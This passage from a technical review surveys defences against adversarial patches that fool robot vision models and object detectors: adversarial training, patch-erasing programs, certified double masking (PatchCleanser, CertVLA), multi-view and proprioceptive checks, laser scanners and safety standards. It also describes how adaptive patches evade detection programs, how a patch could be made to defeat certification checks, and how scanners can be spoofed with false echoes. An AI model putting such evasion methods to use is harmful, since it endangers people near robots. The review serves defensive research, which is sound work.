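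| Training on faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The noise contributed more than the patches. A detector trained on patches alone scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, no better than an undefended one, and adding the noise raised the score to 72.8. Larger training patches did not help either. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

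PBCAT helped some detectors more than others. It raised the AdvPatch score of DN-DETR, which contains a transformer, from 2.4 to 56.3, but raised the score of FCOS, a convolutional detector, only from 53.9 to 58.0. The study did not include YOLO or a robot. In four videos of people in patterned clothes, the defended Faster R-CNN detected the people in most frames, but the makers of the clothes had optimised the patterns against other detectors.

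Researchers have trained CLIP-type encoders to keep their features steady under faint noise, using an objective much like the second term in Xu and colleagues' objective, but with noise in place of the patch. A robot developer could use such an encoder without knowing what attack to expect. Judging by the Faster R-CNN results, noise training should give partial protection against patches, and more against patterns that cover a large area. However, FCOS trained on noise alone scored 29.9 against AdvPatch, well below the undefended version, so the benefit is far from certain. The developer would also have to retrain the rest of the policy if the new encoder's features differed much from the old ones.

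### Finding and erasing the patch

An engineer can defend a detector without retraining it by first running each image through a program that looks for patches and paints over them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), also from ICCV, compared 11 defences, most of this kind, on 94 patches made with 13 attacks and 11 detectors.

Without a patch in the image, the detectors had an average precision of 92.7 for people. Three defences left this almost unchanged, and the largest drop from any defence was about 6 points. A defence can leave the score unchanged simply because it rarely finds anything. SAC, a network that outlines patches, did not lower the score on clean images, but average precision was only 4.2 when a rectangular patch called AdvCloak was in view. Retraining SAC on the study's larger collection of patches, which did not include AdvCloak, raised the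 score to 71.3. The same retraining raised the score of another defence, Ad-YOLO, only from 18.3 to 22.4.

Filling the hole left by the removed patch with black, grey or a reconstructed background worked about equally well, so the difficulty lies in finding the patch.

An adaptive attack on a program that finds patches has to keep the patch harmful while hiding it from the program. The attacks in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* add the program's output to their objective where they can. They reward smoothness against a defence that looks for abrupt changes between pixels, and make the patch blend in against one that looks for areas that do not fit the scene. Li and colleagues recomputed attacks against ten defences that do not use adversarial training, and none scored above 6 against either clothing pattern.

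On a robot, erasing suspected patches carries a danger that image tests do not measure. Some of these programs mistake ordinary background for a patch, according to the ICCV comparison. A program that blacks out a patterned shirt may remove the best evidence that a person is there. It would be safer for the robot to treat a suspected patch as an unknown obstacle and slow down.

Removal can also help against patches that cause false detections of people. Two of the nine defences tested eliminated these detections, but Ad-YOLO did not help because it labelled the patches as people.

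One later version was tested in conditions closer to a robot's. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) adds a layer to YOLOv5x that detects patches as well as the objects beneath them. The paper reports that this made adaptive attacks on tracking less successful in AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars.

### Double masking, step by step

Every defence so far rests on tests, so a stronger attack may still defeat it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the output on a given image. The most widely used method, double masking, comes from PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published for image classifiers in 2022. It works as follows:

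1. A program covers one square of the image with a plain mask and classifies the result, then repeats this with the mask in other positions. The positions overlap enough that at least one mask completely hides any patch up to the stated size.
2. If all the labels agree, the program outputs that label.
3. If they disagree, the program takes each masked image with a minority label and adds a second mask, trying every position. If the label never changes, the program outputs it. If no minority label passes, it outputs the majority label.

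The proof assumes that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, one of the masks hides it and the classifier labels that masked image correctly, so a unanimous result must be correct. A wrong minority label fails step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the image with the hidden patch passes step 3, because the patch stays hidden under every second mask.

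The cost depends on the number of masks. For masks with sides of M pixels, spaced s pixels apart, the largest patch the proof covers has sides of

P = M − s + 1

With M = 75 and s = 38, P is 38 pixels, and a 224-by-224-pixel image needs 5 by 5 masks. Covering the 50-pixel patches common in attacks on VLA models would require s = 26 and 7 by 7 masks, which would raise the number of mask pairs from 625 to 2,401.

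### From a label to a sequence of movements

A proof about a classifier's label does not extend to a robot arm's movements, for three reasons. First, two movements that do the same job usually differ slightly, so requiring an exact match, as with labels, would reject nearly everything. Second, a rollout contains many decisions. If each passed the check independently with a probability of 99%, only about 61% of rollouts with 50 decisions would pass at every step. Third, each movement changes the next camera image, so a proof for one image does not cover the images that follow.

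Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) adapted double masking to deal with these difficulties in *CertVLA*. Several of these researchers had also designed the transferable patch UPA-RFAS. For each decision, their program looks for a single-masked image whose predicted movement stays roughly the same wherever it adds a second mask. Some pairs of masks hide the gripper and others hide only an empty table, so Lu and colleagues measured how much each pair changes the movement in clean runs and express every difference as a multiple of this normal variation.

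Lu and colleagues then set one tolerance for all pairs. Each clean calibration run has a score, the smallest tolerance at which all its decisions pass. With 19 runs, the tolerance is the 10th-smallest score if the permitted rejection rate is 50%, and the 18th-smallest if it is 10%. A lower permitted rate therefore means a larger tolerance and a looser guarantee. In their main tests they chose 50%, so the certificate may reject up to half of all runs with no patch in view.

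When every decision in a rollout passes, each movement is provably within tolerance of one that the policy would have predicted from the same position with the patch hidden. This holds for any patch up to the size limit, even one designed against the defence. The proof covers the outcome of the task only if one assumes that movements within tolerance always lead to success. It also does not limit how far the arm can drift. If the tolerance allowed an error of 2 mm per movement, the errors could add up to 20 cm over 100 movements unless the policy corrected its course.

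The table gives results in LIBERO for patches and for patterns covering an object's surface. "Certified" counts only rollouts that succeeded and passed every check.

| Policy | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Pattern: success | Pattern: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
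| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

On a real two-armed robot, a printed patch lowered π0.5's successes from 9 in 10 trials to 4. With the defence, π0.5 succeeded in 6 trials, 3 of which were certified. The difference between 4 and 6 successes could easily be chance.

The certified rates apply to the attacks that Lu and colleagues used. An attacker could instead design a patch to make the checks fail, and the robot would then continue with an uncertified movement. Stopping would be safer, but with the chosen tolerance the robot might also stop in half of its ordinary runs.

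The limit on patch size is another difficulty on a moving robot. A patch that spans 38 pixels at 60 cm from the camera spans 76 at 30 cm, so the guarantee can stop holding for a wrist camera as the gripper approaches the patch. The checks also take time. With 25 masks, each decision needs between 26 and 650 runs of the policy. If each run took 0.1 seconds and the robot did them one after another, a decision would take between 2.6 and 65 seconds.

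### More views and other sensors

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on second cameras than the earlier comparison between different policies, because they attacked one policy's cameras separately. Undefended OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97% of Goal rollouts with no patch, 89% with a patch in the fixed camera's images, 61% with one in the wrist camera's images and 22% with both. Patching both reduced success by 75 percentage points, far more than the 44 points obtained by adding the two separate losses. Each camera evidently compensates for part of the error in the other. A patch that both cameras can see removes this protection. Liu and colleagues placed such a patch beneath the object a simulated robot had to pick up.

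A robot with one camera can get a second view by moving. Wang and colleagues distinguish active defences of this sort from passive ones. Viewing a person from the side should help against many clothing patterns, which tend to work best from the front and back. A second view should help less against a patch optimised to work from many viewpoints, like the one Chen and colleagues put on a television. Moving also takes time, and the robot must not approach the person while it looks.

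A defence can also compare the camera image with readings that no patch can alter. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses proprioception, the robot's own measurement of its joint positions, to check whether the image features can be trusted. The method needs no retraining, and the paper reports tests on two VLA models, with adaptive attacks and a real robot. The method fits Fu and colleagues' theory that patches mislead a policy about where its own arm is. It may miss an attack that hides a person's hand but leaves the arm's appearance intact, because the joint readings contain no information about the hand.

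Distance sensors address that problem more directly. A safety laser scanner measures the distance to nearby objects and triggers a protective stop when one comes too close. It doesn't use the encoder, so a printed pattern has little effect on it. The trigger distance must allow for the person's movement as well as the robot's. The robot in the earlier stopping example, moving at 1.5 m/s, travels 1.2 metres in the 1.3 seconds before it stops. Safety calculations usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s, so someone walking towards the robot covers 2.1 metres in that time. The scanner must therefore trigger at 3.3 metres or more. If the robot is moving at 0.5 m/s, with the same reaction time and braking, 1.3 metres is enough, so slowing down is an effective precaution when the camera's output is doubtful.

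Scanners have weaknesses too. Many measure in one flat plane near the floor, so they detect legs but miss an arm reaching across a table. Glass and very dark surfaces can give poor readings, and an attacker with suitable equipment can inject false laser echoes. Stopping can also be dangerous if the robot is holding something heavy or needs to keep moving to stay upright. A robot that takes objects from people's hands can't stop whenever a hand comes near, so it needs limits on speed and force. It also needs a separate check on what is between its fingers, as the gripper that closed on a hand showed.

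### Safety standards and the EU Machinery Regulation

Robot-safety standards deal with this problem mainly by keeping safety functions separate from ordinary control. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires manufacturers to assess hazards and to make functions such as protective stops highly reliable, even when a component fails. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements where security affects safety. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, requires a means of detecting people in the vehicle's path. Developers would find it hard to show that a large vision encoder is this reliable, so in practice they use the encoder for the robot's task and a simpler certified sensor to trigger protective stops.

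The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, goes further on deliberate attacks by requiring control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. A printed patch arguably counts as one, since researchers have published working examples. The regulation also requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. It is debatable whether this includes an encoder whose parameters don't change after delivery. Neither the standards nor the regulation sets out a test for adversarial patches, so manufacturers have to design their own.

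### A minimal evaluation protocol

The published tests leave different gaps:

| Defence | Cost with no patch | Recomputed attack | Closed loop | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning | About 1.5 points of success | Yes, by another group; success fell to 44–85% | Yes | Not measured |
| SARF | 0.3 points of success | Yes, with one objective | Yes | Not measured |
| PBCAT | 0.8 points of average precision | Yes | No | Detection of people only |
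| Erasing the patch | 0 to 6 points of average precision | Yes; clothing patterns defeated all those tested | Rarely | Detection of people only |
| CertVLA | Up to half of clean runs uncertified | Proof covers all patches up to the size limit | Yes | Not measured |

A test that fills these gaps would need at least the following:

1. **Outcomes that matter.** Record every contact with a person or dummy, the speed and force of the contact, the smallest distance and the number of unnecessary stops. Report task success separately.
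2. **Control patches.** Test the robot with no patch, a random patch, an ordinary picture and an optimised patch, all of the same size and in the same places. Run all four with and without the defence.
3. **Adaptive attacks.** Recompute the patch against the complete defended system, including any program that erases patches or checks consistency. Use at least two objectives, one that displaces the encoder's features and one that changes the robot's movements or removes the person's box.
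4. **Several patches per attack.** Repeat the optimisation at least five times from different starting points, because patches from the same method can differ greatly in strength, as Tae and Lee's results suggest.
5. **Closed-loop trials with dummies.** Use simulation to find the most dangerous positions, then print the patches and run the real robot towards a soft, human-sized dummy, both standing still and crossing its path. For an arm, put a model hand beside the object. Run one set of trials with all safety sensors active. In a second set, at low speed, record the scanner's output without letting it stop the robot, to find out how often the scanner alone prevented a collision.
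6. **Confidence intervals.** Fix the number of trials in advance and publish the raw counts. A success rate of 65 in 100 has a 95% interval of about 55 to 74%. If the robot never touches the dummy in 10 trials, the true contact rate could still be as high as 26%, and it takes about 300 trials without contact to bring that limit down to 1%. Those 300 trials should be spread over several patches and positions, because repeating one harmless patch 300 times reveals nothing about the next one.
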